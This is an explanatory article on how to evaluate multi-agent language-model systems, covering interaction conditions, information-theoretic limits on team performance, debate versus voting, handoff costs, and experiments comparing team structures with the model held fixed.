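# How to evaluate the behaviour of multi-agent AI systems and what conditions to report

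## What a multi-agent system consists of and what an evaluation of it measures

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents and the software that runs them. The agents affect one another through messages, shared memory or a common environment. Each agent is a language model set up to act in steps, with instructions, a memory and usually tools, such as web search or a program that executes code. Developers build these systems to write software, search the web and analyse company finances, and researchers use them to simulate human behaviour.

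Evaluating a multi-agent system means gathering evidence about what it does and judging it from that evidence. The system's behaviour depends on its models and on how the designers arranged them: each agent's instructions, which agents can write to each other, what each agent can see, how the group settles on one result, and when it stops. Readers can't interpret a result well unless they know exactly what it describes and the conditions under which the evaluator obtained it.

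*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt. An agent built on a language model has two parts, the model and the code around it, which the book calls the harness. The harness composes the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools, keeps track of the state and repeats this cycle without a person guiding each step. Putting the same model into a different harness therefore gives a different agent.

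### A writer, a reviewer and a coordinator

An invented example illustrates the other terms. A firm sets up three agents to produce a report on the heat pump market. The writer searches the web and drafts the text. The reviewer checks the draft and lists errors. The coordinator divides the work, passes drafts and comments between the other two, and decides when the report is finished. All three may run on the same model.

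An agent's *role* is its instructions, permissions and goal within the group. The reviewer's role, for instance, might allow it to open web pages but not to edit the draft. The *interaction protocol* is the set of rules for who may send what to whom, in what order, and when the exchange ends. In this team, the writer sends a draft to the coordinator, which forwards it to the reviewer. The comments come back by the same route, and the exchange stops after at most three rounds. *Topology* is the part of the protocol that determines which agents can reach which others. Here everything passes through the coordinator. If the firm let the writer and the reviewer message each other directly, the topology would change, but the roles could stay the same.

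*Shared context* is the information that all agents in the group can see. The client's brief might be in the shared context, while the pages that the writer opened are only in the writer's memory. A reviewer that sees only the draft can catch two figures that contradict each other, but it can't tell that the writer misread a table. The *decision rule* is the procedure that turns the agents' separate outputs into one result. In the example, the coordinator chooses, but three writers who disagree about a sales figure could also take a majority vote or continue until they reach consensus. The *interaction conditions* of a result are the roles, protocol, shared context and decision rule, together with the budget, the partners and the environment.

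The firm would probably use a *framework* such as AutoGen or LangGraph, a software library that implements agents and carries messages between them, instead of programming the message passing itself. Frameworks have built-in defaults that affect the team whether or not anyone at the firm has looked at them. In *MASEval*, which presents a library for testing multi-agent systems, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) name three kinds of default: the system prompts (standing instructions to the model), the mechanism that connects tools to the agent, and error handling.

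A *run* is one complete execution of the system, here from the client's brief to the finished report. Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so the same team with the same brief can write a different report on the next run. The *log* of a run is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and changes of state; papers also call it a trace or a trajectory. For every repetition of each task, the library of Emde and colleagues sets up the environment and the agents, lets them run, collects the logs, computes the metrics from them and stores the outcome with the configuration that produced it. It keeps a separate message history for each agent, so if the reviewer approves a wrong figure, the evaluator can look up what information the reviewer had at the time.

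### A formal description

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put these ingredients into a compact notation before comparing team structures by experiment. They write an agent system as

*S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω),

where *A* is the set of agents, *E* the environment they share, *C* the communication topology and Ω the orchestration policy, that is, the rules that steer the group. Each agent has four components of its own: a reasoning policy (typically a language model), a set of possible actions (calls to particular tools with particular parameters), an internal memory, and a decision function π that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next action.

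The agent works in a loop. At step *t* it has a history *h*ₜ, which starts with the task specification. It chooses an action αₜ = π(*h*ₜ), the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ = *E*(αₜ), and the pair (αₜ, *o*ₜ) is added to the end of the history. For example, the writer searches for heat pump sales, receives a list of pages, and picks its next action with that list in its history. When the history grows longer than the model can take in at once, the software cuts it, so an agent late in a long run may be acting on an incomplete record of its own work.

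When *A* contains only one agent, the description covers a single-agent system. Kim and colleagues still count a writer that rereads and corrects its own draft as one agent, because the criticism happens inside the same decision loop. Evaluators often compare a group with a *single-agent baseline*, which is one agent given the same task, tools, information and compute as the group.

For larger groups they distinguish four topologies:

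- independent: each agent sends its output to an aggregator and none of them talk to each other;
- centralized: an orchestrator exchanges messages with each agent, as the coordinator does in the example;
- decentralized: every agent can message every other;
- hybrid: an orchestrator, plus some direct links between agents.

The orchestration policy determines how the agents' outputs are combined, whether the orchestrator can override the other agents, whether memory persists between rounds, and when the group stops. One can estimate in advance how many model calls these choices require. If each agent takes up to *k* steps, a single agent makes on the order of *k* calls, while a centralized group of *n* agents makes on the order of *r* × *n* × *k* calls over *r* rounds, plus the orchestrator's own. For a writer and a reviewer with ten steps each and three rounds, that is about 60 calls, compared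 with 10 for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what the agents do. For example, the coordinator is coordinating when it assigns the chapter on prices to the writer and communicating when it forwards the reviewer's comments. The two are hard to distinguish when agents debate a question as peers, because the same messages convey findings and steer the group.

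### Information, coordination and agents

The single symbol Ω covers a lot in this notation, and Kim and colleagues treat topology as only one design dimension alongside specialisation, memory and how outputs are combined. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives a finer breakdown. It divides a system into an information layer (the data, tools, retrieved text and sensors available to any agent), a coordination layer (the structure of the interaction), and an agent layer (how each agent works internally, typically a call to a language model with a prompt for its role). The coordination layer refers to agents only by their interfaces, without specifying which model is behind them, and it fixes seven things.

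| Element | What it fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent endpoints | The name of each agent and the form of its input and output | The reviewer takes a draft and returns a list of errors |
| Communication topology | Who may address whom, possibly changing by round | Writer and reviewer write only to the coordinator |
| Authority distribution | Which agent, or which rule, decides each class of question | The coordinator accepts or rejects the final text |
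| Synchronisation regime | Whether agents act on receiving a message, all together in rounds, or each at its own pace | The reviewer starts when a draft arrives |
| Aggregation rules | How separate outputs become one | The coordinator merges the corrected chapters |
| Termination conditions | When the exchange ends | After three rounds, or earlier if the reviewer finds no errors |
| Failure handling | What happens after silence, malformed output or lasting disagreement | The coordinator asks once more, then goes on without the review |

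Some of these are easy to overlook. Two teams with identical topologies can still differ in authority, because the coordinator may decide the final text or only relay messages between peers who criticise each other. Aggregation matters because averaging can cancel out the errors of independent agents, whereas a rule that selects one answer can select the worst. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov observe that failure handling is typically implicit and improvised. Systems built on language models often need it, since their messages are ordinary prose and the software can only check afterwards whether a reply has the expected form. The list has no separate entry for memory between rounds, which Kim and colleagues include.

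Separating the layers lets an experimenter hold one fixed while changing another. In their own study, which used forecasting questions, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov varied the coordination layer and kept the model, tools, prompt template and length limit on each call the same. They did not hold total compute constant. A pipeline that passes text through three stages uses more compute than three agents answering in parallel, and they count this difference as a property of the arrangement.

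These layers overlap, though. Role instructions belong to the agent layer and decision authority to the coordination layer, so a sentence in the reviewer's prompt that gives it a veto belongs to both. Messages also carry information, so changing the topology changes what information the writer has at a given moment, even if the same tools and documents remain available.

### From evidence to judgment

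The position paper *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluation as a mapping *E*: 𝒳 → 𝒴. 𝒳 is the evidence the evaluator accepts, and 𝒴 is the range of possible judgments (a score, a ranking, a pass or fail, a written diagnosis). *E*, which here no longer stands for the environment, is the procedure for reaching a judgment from the evidence.

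In the familiar kind of test, a model answers a fixed question, and the evaluator compares the answer with a reference or has a judge rate it. The evidence is small, the evaluator knows its form in advance, and nothing the model does affects the next question. Xuan and colleagues call this response-centred evaluation and want to keep it because it is cheap and repeatable and makes comparison easy. Interactive evaluation, as they define it, admits as evidence the trajectories that the interaction generates: observations, actions, tool calls, the replies of users or other agents, intermediate drafts, costs and the final outcome. The evaluator of the heat pump team cannot write this material down in advance, because the reviewer's comments depend on the draft and the next draft depends on those comments.

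They set three conditions for interaction in this sense. The system operates in a loop with something outside it; what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before; and that dependence matters for the judgment. Several things that look interactive fail the test:

- A dialogue of many turns does not qualify if someone wrote all the prompts beforehand and they come in the same order whatever the system answers.
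- Many tool calls do not qualify if they are only hidden computation, like a calculator that the writer uses on the way to a total, and change neither the state nor the evidence.
- Long reasoning or self-criticism does not qualify by itself, because it takes place without an external loop.

A short task with one search can qualify if the search result changes what follows and the evaluator takes that into account. The number of agents does not determine what qualifies either. An evaluator who reads and marks only the finished heat pump report has carried out a response-centred evaluation of a multi-agent system.

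Collecting logs makes little difference if the procedure *E* does not use them. Xuan and colleagues placed a representative set of benchmarks on a map of evidence types and judgment types. Most clustered around task success, and few assessed whether a system recovers from errors. The map gives an impression of the field rather than exact shares, since they do not present it as a census.

Scoring only task success means choosing to treat all successful runs as equivalent. Xuan and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that task success is the only robust measure and that judgments about process are subjective. Suppose one team gets a figure right because the reviewer caught the writer's mistake, and another because the writer happened to make none. The difference is irrelevant to a client who wants this one report, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the reviewer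 is useful. Xuan and colleagues therefore choose the kind of evaluation according to the claim, and recommend the more demanding kind only where the claim needs evidence from the agents' interaction.

### What a score can be about

The *unit of evaluation* is the thing that a score or finding is about. It may differ from the *unit of replication*, which is what an evaluator must repeat independently for a statistical claim to hold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses "unit of evaluation" for the material that the evaluator scores, which is the output for a language model and the complete sequence of actions for an agentic system. Here, outputs and action sequences are evidence about the unit of evaluation. The heat pump team has at least five candidates for that unit.

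- The model: a claim about it would be that one language model does better than another in the same role, with everything around it unchanged.
- The agent with its tools: a claim about it would be that this reviewer, with its model, instructions, memory and search tool, finds a certain share of the errors in a draft.
- The whole system: a claim about it would be that this team, with its roles, protocol, decision rule and framework, produces reports of a certain quality under stated conditions.
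- The agent in its environment: a claim about it would be that the reviewer behaves in a certain way towards particular partners and in particular surroundings, for example that it objects less often when the writer sounds confident.
- The interacting population: a claim about it would be that a pattern arises across many agents in contact with one another, such as a wrong figure spreading from team to team, which no single agent displays alone.

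Evaluators can use the same log to test several of these claims and reach different answers. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may lack a capacity on its own but show it when it runs in a harness or with other agents. In their example, coordination failed in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but play became reasonable with explicit steps for reasoning and verification. It can therefore be true both that the model cannot coordinate in Hanabi and that the system can.

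An evaluator has to specify which parts of a system belong to the unit being tested. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, call the line between that unit and everything else the candidate boundary. For example, the writer's software has a rule for discarding old search results when the history gets too long. If the candidate is the model, this rule is part of the test setup and must be the same for every model compared, but if the candidate is the complete agent system, a better rule is a legitimate advantage of that system. The evaluator also needs what Zhu and colleagues call a condition policy, which states whether the factors outside the boundary are held fixed, matched across candidates, or varied over a range declared in advance. A material difference that is neither part of the candidate nor part of the declared variation is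 an uncontrolled confound. The firm would introduce one if it tried two models as reviewer, gave each a differently worded prompt, and credited the better result to the model.

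## What theory says about how the conditions combine

The effect of each condition under which agents interact depends on the other conditions, so an evaluator cannot measure the effects one at a time and add them up. For example, the effect of a decision rule depends on what the agents share. Whether a second agent helps depends on what it knows that the first doesn't, and on how well the first uses the information it has. Researchers have derived several of these dependencies mathematically, but mostly for idealised agents that use their information as well as possible, so it matters how far a real system departs from that ideal.

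### Three reviewers and three decision rules

Suppose three reviewers independently check the items in a report. Each flags a flawed item with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.2. If one flag is enough to send an item back, a flaw gets through only when all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. The panel catches 99.2% of flaws but wrongly flags 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of sound items. If a majority decides, the panel catches 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of flaws and wrongly flags 10.4% of sound items. If all three must flag an item, the panel catches 51.2% of flaws and wrongly flags 0.8% of sound items.

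The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a batch of 1,000 items, 100 of them flawed, the one-flag rule misses about one flawed item and sends back 439 sound ones, while the unanimity rule misses 49 flawed items and sends back seven sound ones.

Now suppose that all three reviewers read the same summary of each item, and that this makes them all reach the same judgment. The three rules then always give the same result. Each rule catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound items, just as a single reviewer does.

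*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) covers the cases in between by assuming that all agents copy one judgment with probability ρ and otherwise judge independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then ρ. The table applies this assumption to the three reviewers. The first number in each cell is the share of flaws caught, and the second is the share of sound items wrongly flagged.

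| Decision rule | Always independent (ρ = 0) | Copying half the time (ρ = 0.5) | Always copying (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag suffices | 99.2% / 48.8% | 89.6% / 34.4% | 80% / 20% |
| Majority | 89.6% / 10.4% | 84.8% / 15.2% | 80% / 20% |
| Unanimity | 51.2% / 0.8% | 65.6% / 10.4% | 80% / 20% |

The effect of a decision rule therefore depends on what the agents share. An evaluator would correctly report no difference between the rules on the copying panel and a very large difference on the independent panel. Readers can learn little from either result unless the evaluator also describes the shared context.

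A majority of many independent reviewers would almost never be wrong, but if the reviewers copy one judgment half the time, the majority is wrong in at least 10% of cases, however many reviewers there are. Anchan and Sen note that this minimum follows from their particular copying assumption. In general, the correlation between pairs of agents gives only a range for the minimum error rate.

Shared context can still help. If the common summary contained the original data and, as a result, the one copied judgment caught 95% of flaws and wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, the copying panel would catch more flaws and wrongly flag fewer sound items than the independent panel under majority rule.

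### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that in principle a group of agents can't do better than one agent that sees everything. They use the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context (no longer the communication topology), and *M* the messages that reach the agent giving the final answer. The argument has four steps.

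1. The agents write their messages from the context, possibly with some randomness, so *M* = *g*(*C*). In the heat pump team, *C* would be the pages the writer opened and *M* the notes it sends on.
2. Anyone who already knows *C* learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*. The notes may be clearer than the pages, but they contain no evidence about heat pump sales that the pages lack.
3. It follows that *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where the mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.
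4. Let *P*ₑ(*X*) be the lowest error rate that any predictor can achieve when it sees only *X*. Take the best predictor that works from *M*. An agent holding *C* could write the same messages for itself, apply the same predictor to them, and be wrong equally often. It may also have a better method available. Therefore *P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*).

The fourth step is enough to establish the conclusion about error rates. It also shows why the argument holds for complicated message rules, since a single agent with the full context could in principle imitate all of them.

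*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for any finite network of agents in which messages never loop back. No such network can do better, on average, than one ideal decision maker that receives all the information entering the network from outside. This includes a debate with a fixed number of rounds, if each agent in each round is counted as a separate node.

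They also measure how much information is lost when agents pass messages. If the final agent states probabilities and an evaluator scores them by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the best achievable score worsens by *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*), the information about the answer *Y* that the context *C* provides beyond the message *M*. The losses add up along a chain of agents, and each is zero or positive. Two chains of equal length can therefore lose very different amounts, so the number of agents or rounds is a poor measure of the loss.

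An experiment by Ao and colleagues shows how large the loss can be in an extreme case. On a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly by itself. In a chain of three agents, where only the first saw the question, accuracy fell to 43.5%, and in a chain of five it was 22.5%, slightly below chance. The researchers had told the first agent to analyse the question without answering it, so it could not pass on an answer, which would have been the most useful information for the other agents.

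A three-agent chain scored 75.2% on a subset of 50 questions when it passed on probabilities for the four options, against 58.1% when it passed on prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the message format. But the first agent had to judge the options under the probability prompt and was not allowed to under the prose prompt, so the comparison changed the agent's task as well as the format.

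### When a group can do better

The data processing argument compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the messages. Real models may fall well short of both. A later version of the paper by Ao and colleagues separates the two sources of error by writing the risk of a wrong decision as

risk = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*),

where *H* is the information available at the final stage. *V*(*H*) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with it, and *e*(*H*) is the additional risk from using it imperfectly. The inequality restricts only *V*. A group can have a worse *V* than a single agent and still make fewer mistakes, if splitting the work reduces *e* by more.

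Tran and Kiela base their qualification on the same possibility. They write *C̃* for the context as the model effectively uses it, after long or noisy input has degraded it. The inequality still guarantees that the messages contain no more information than *C*, but they may contain more than *C̃*. Suppose the writer has opened 60 pages and overlooks a table on page 40. Two agents that read 30 pages each might both produce accurate notes, and a third agent could answer correctly from those notes, even though they contain less information than the 60 pages. Tran and Kiela predict that the single agent's advantage shrinks as degradation increases and that a well-designed group may eventually outperform it. They also test this prediction by experiment.

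They also present their argument as a comparison under equal budgets of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning, but the derivation doesn't include a budget. *P*ₑ(*C*) is the error rate of the best possible predictor, regardless of how much compute it needs or whether any existing model can compute it. If a second agent runs on a different model with more medical knowledge, the theorem assumes that the ideal single predictor has that knowledge too, although the single agent a firm can buy may not.

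A simpler exception arises when agents have private information. The argument assumes that one agent holds the whole context, which is false if only the writer has access to a paid sales database and only the reviewer has access to the firm's internal accounts. The right benchmark is then an agent that has both, and a group can easily beat either of its members. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent decision making* that voting and debate can extract no more information than the agents' pooled private information.

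Tools can help in the same way. Ao and colleagues show that self-criticism cannot lower *V* if it only rereads the existing material, but an outside check or a test that executes code can. Rereading may still reduce *e*, for instance when the reviewer notices a mistake.

How close a group gets to the upper limit depends on what the protocol lets agents send. In one task from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent has an error code and another has a manual that lists a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. Half of the decisions are yes and half are no, so neither agent alone can do better than a fifty-fifty forecast. If the protocol lets them report only probabilities, their forecasts don't change with the right decision, so no aggregation rule can recover it. If the first agent sends the code, the second can look up the decision.

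The right message also depends on whether the receiver can ask again. In an example from the later version by Ao and colleagues, a service centre can handle eleven of twelve appointments itself and needs an outside provider for one. A specialist who can send only one yes or no can report either whether one particular provider is available or whether any provider is. A yes to the first question sometimes completes the plan at once. After a yes to the second, the coordinator knows only that looking at the record again will complete the plan, which is useless if the protocol doesn't allow another look.

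*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes cases where two replies are both correct and both determine the right action, but the agent that has to act can use only one of them. This again concerns *e*, not *V*, so an evaluator can't establish that communication worked by checking only the content of the messages.

### When structure and information change together

Because both information and structure can improve results, a comparison that changes both at once has an identification problem. Let *R*(*s*, *i*) be the error rate of a system with structure *s* and information *i*. An evaluator compares a single agent, with structure *s*₀ and information *i*₀, with a team, which has *s*₁ and *i*₁. The improvement splits into two parts:

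*R*(*s*₀, *i*₀) − *R*(*s*₁, *i*₁) = [*R*(*s*₀, *i*₀) − *R*(*s*₀, *i*₁)] + [*R*(*s*₀, *i*₁) − *R*(*s*₁, *i*₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of giving the single agent the team's information, and the second is the effect of the team structure when the single agent and the team have the same information. Both brackets contain *R*(*s*₀, *i*₁), which the evaluator has not measured.

If a team makes more searches than a single writer, comparing their error rates does not isolate the effect of the team structure. Suppose the writer makes five searches and gets 20% of the figures wrong, while the team makes fifteen and gets 12% wrong. If the writer would also have got 12% wrong with the results of all fifteen searches, the team structure made no difference. If it would still have got 20% wrong, the structure accounts for the whole improvement. If it would have got 8% wrong, the structure increased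 errors, but the extra searches reduced them by more.

Ao and colleagues draw this conclusion from a theorem about agents that all work from the same evidence. For a given limit on the size of the final message, the best network does only as well as the best single message to the final agent. The network's structure therefore matters only through its effect on what the final agent receives. They recommend comparing designs with the same outside information and the same capacity for the final message, and counting any extra retrieval, tool output or shared workspace as a change in information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who kept web search off in all five of their configurations for this reason, call the result a "non-identifiability theorem". Ao and colleagues present it as a remark on what their theorem implies for experiments. The remark explains why comparisons without these controls fail,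 but it doesn't establish how many published comparisons lack them.

Access to information alone can have a very large effect. Ao and colleagues asked a single agent about 200 invented entities, which no model could have seen in training. It answered 24.3% correctly without a lookup tool, which is close to chance, and 82.7% with one. An evaluator who gave the tool only to a team would have seen a similar gain and might have attributed it to the team. Access to Wikipedia didn't help the single agent on the 200 ordinary questions, where accuracy was 87.2% with it and 90.7% without, presumably because the model had already learned most of what it could find there.

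Three agents searching in parallel can collect more pages in an hour than one agent can. If the evaluation is of the whole system, matching the information removes this real benefit of using a team. But to show that dividing roles or discussing findings improves the use of the same evidence, the evaluator has to run the missing case, in which a single agent gets everything the team found.

### Debate and the expected belief

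In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ask how much the discussion adds to the vote. In their model, each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent picks its answer at random, with probabilities that on average equal its beliefs. After each round, each answer the agent can see, including its own, adds one to the weight the agent gives that answer.

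Take five agents that all start with weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each believes the correct answer with 60%. All of them see all five answers. On average three of the answers are correct, and the new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is again 60%. In a particular debate it will usually move. Four correct answers raise it to 70%, and one correct answer lowers it to 40%. But the rises and falls balance out, so the expected belief after the next round always equals the current one:

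𝔼[*p*ᵢ,ₜ | weights at *t* − 1] = *p*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁,

where *p*ᵢ,ₜ is agent *i*'s belief in the correct answer after round *t*. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Choi and colleagues prove this for the case where agent *i*'s belief equals the average belief of the agents it can see, itself included. This condition holds when all agents start with the same beliefs and everyone sees everyone. It fails if, for example, one agent starts at 40% and the others it sees average 70%. The update then raises the weaker agent's belief, while a strong agent among weaker ones gets worse on average. For unequal agents, they prove a similar result about a measure of the group's collective belief, so mixing strong and weak agents does not by itself make debate productive.

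The update rule is at least as important, and arguably less realistic. It counts answers and gives each the same weight, so a careful proof has no more influence than a guess. People who expect debate to help usually do so because they think good reasons persuade. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) changes the model so that agents also weigh one another's confidence. If agents tend to be more confident in correct answers, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique that each agent forms after reading the others' responses. This critique makes the expected belief drift, and the paper describes a way to train models so that it drifts towards the correct answer. If the critique favoured persuasive mistakes, belief would drift the other way.

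Anchan and Sen point out that the group decision can change even when the expected belief does not. In the example, a majority vote of the five agents before any discussion is correct 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five have seen the same answers and hold the same new belief, which may be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Averaged over these cases, the expected belief is still 60%, but the vote is correct only 66.7% of the time. The discussion has made the agents' errors more alike, as the shared summary did for the three reviewers, so voting corrects slightly fewer of them.

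Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, a vote without debate 76.9%, and the best of nine debate arrangements 73.8%. On simple arithmetic, the vote was correct 99% of the time before debate and 76% after two rounds in which all agents saw one another's answers. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theoretical model predicts. Debate did slightly better than the vote in some settings, including medical questions on which the agents had different professional personas (84.2% against 82.4%). The experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with a partial check on a 32-billion-parameter model, and nearly all the tasks had short answers that are easy to count.

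The researchers also ran a debate in which any agent that gave the correct answer kept it from then on, to find out how much an update that favours the truth could improve accuracy. Accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds rose from about 50% to 68%. Nobody could use this rule in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but the result shows that agents in ordinary debate were abandoning correct answers they had already given.

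*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the result of Choi and colleagues with a more favourable one by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as joint inference about a hidden concept and prove conditions under which it beats a majority vote. One condition is that a correct answer is present at the start. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they assume that agents respond to one another in different ways. To apply either theorem, an evaluator would need evidence on how the agents change their answers, such as how often a correct minority persuades the majority and how often the reverse happens.

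### Attention costs and handoff costs

The data processing argument leaves open whether a single agent's use of its context degrades enough to justify using a group. Anchan and Sen propose a deliberately simplified model for calculating the loss from each approach. A task consists of *L* steps, all of which must succeed. A single agent keeps its whole history, so its context grows by *k* tokens per step, and its chance of failing at a step increases with context length. They call the resulting loss the attention tax. A group can avoid it by starting a new agent with only a short summary in its context, but each summary may omit something that later steps need. They call that loss the handoff tax, *h*.

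If ε is the probability of failing at a step, the model assigns the step a cost of *g* = −log(1 − ε). The costs add up, and the probability that the whole task succeeds is *e* to the power of minus the total. Suppose a new agent takes over at every step. At step *t* the single agent's attention tax is

*a*ₜ = *g*(*c*₀ + *kt*) − *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*),

where *c*₀ is the length of the task description and *s* that of the summary. The chain of new agents is more likely to succeed exactly when the sum of *a*ₜ from step 2 to step *L* exceeds (*L* − 1)*h*.

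Anchan and Sen illustrate this with the task of reconciling a ledger, one transaction per step. They compare a single agent with a chain of agents that hands off after every transaction. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and the summary passed on at a handoff takes 300. The chance of failure at each step is about 0.2% plus 0.0005% for every token in context, and each handoff adds about 2%. From step 12 onwards, the single agent is more likely to fail at each step than the chain is, even counting the handoff. This advantage makes up for the chain's earlier handoffs only once the ledger has 22 transactions, so a single agent should handle any shorter ledger. With ten transactions, the single agent succeeds on 84% of ledgers and the chain on 75%. With fifty, the single agent succeeds on 6% and the chain on 22%.

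Handing over after every transaction is also wasteful. If *λ* is the increase in cost per token, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2*h*/*λk*), which is four to five in the example. So a group can do worse than a single agent because it divided the work too finely, and testing one division doesn't show whether another would have helped.

The model predicts that groups help on long tasks when accuracy falls noticeably as the context grows and little information is lost in each handoff. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, the single agent does at least as well at every task length. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion for an agent that uses its context perfectly. At the other extreme, Anchan and Sen discuss a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved in a million steps. Over so many steps, even a loss of one in a hundred thousand per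 handoff would make the attempt fail, but the agents passed on the complete position of the disks, so no information needed to be lost.

These benefits come from clearing the context and don't require a second agent. In the model, a single agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary is equivalent to a group, with the same handoff tax and the same reduction in attention tax. A team that beats a single agent with a growing history may therefore have no advantage over a single agent that summarises its history.

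For repeated answers to the same question, the model predicts that a majority vote over many parallel answers eventually beats one agent that thinks for the same total time, provided that most of the answers are wrong together less often than the single agent would be with unlimited time to think. As with the three reviewers, extra answers justify the extra compute only to the extent that their errors differ.

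Anchan and Sen tested the model by running gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, on generated ledgers. Its failure rate per step rose from 2.7% in contexts below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. From these rates and a separate measurement of the handoff tax, they calculated that handing over every five transactions should help on ledgers of ten or more transactions. They then compared a single agent with a group on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The single agent reached the correct final balance on 49% of ledgers with 20 transactions, 4% with 50 and none with 100. The group did so on 64%, 18% and 10%. On a related measure of success that excluded errors in percentage fees, the predictions were within nine percentage points of the results.

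This supports the attention part of the model better than the handoff part. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036, but its 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't show that handoffs hurt performance. All three lengths tested were above the predicted crossover, and nobody has yet checked whether the single agent does better below it. Anchan and Sen also finalized the details of their analysis after the runs were complete. Both arrangements had the same token allowance per step, but the group's handoff notes didn't count toward it, and at 20 transactions the group generated about twice as much text as the single agent.

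In an earlier pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The share of wrong results rose only from 5.5% without the extra text to 6.0% with the longest, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Under the theory, there is no reason to use a group on such problems if only wrong arithmetic counts as failure. If a missing answer line also counts, the theory implies that a group is worth using for tasks of more than about a hundred steps.

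## Experiments that change the team structure and hold the model fixed

In theory, a team of agents has some advantages over a single agent and some disadvantages. To find out which matter more in practice, researchers run the same language model on the same tasks in several team structures. Four such comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover office work, web research, programming, exam questions and forecasting. Teams did far better than a single agent on some tasks and far worse on others. The meaning of these results depends on what the researchers kept equal between the single agent and the team.

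### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They combined five structures (a single agent and the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams described earlier) with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5 nano up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran all nine models in all five structures on four benchmarks (180 configurations). On two more benchmarks they ran eight models (80 configurations), because Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each team had three working agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralized and hybrid structures. All 260 configurations used the same task prompts and tools, and the researchers aimed to give them equal compute.

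The table shows average scores across models, with the change relative to the single agent's score in brackets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 50 | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
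| WorkBench (office tasks) | 100 | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 20 | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 20 | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

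The 80.8% relative gain on Finance Agent is 28 percentage points, while the 70.0% relative loss on PlanCraft is 40 points. The gain looks larger in relative terms because the single agent started from a lower score on Finance Agent. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, which shows neither the large gain nor the large loss. On the two benchmarks with 20 tasks, the 95% interval for one model in one structure typically extends about 20 percentage points either way, so those results are only rough.

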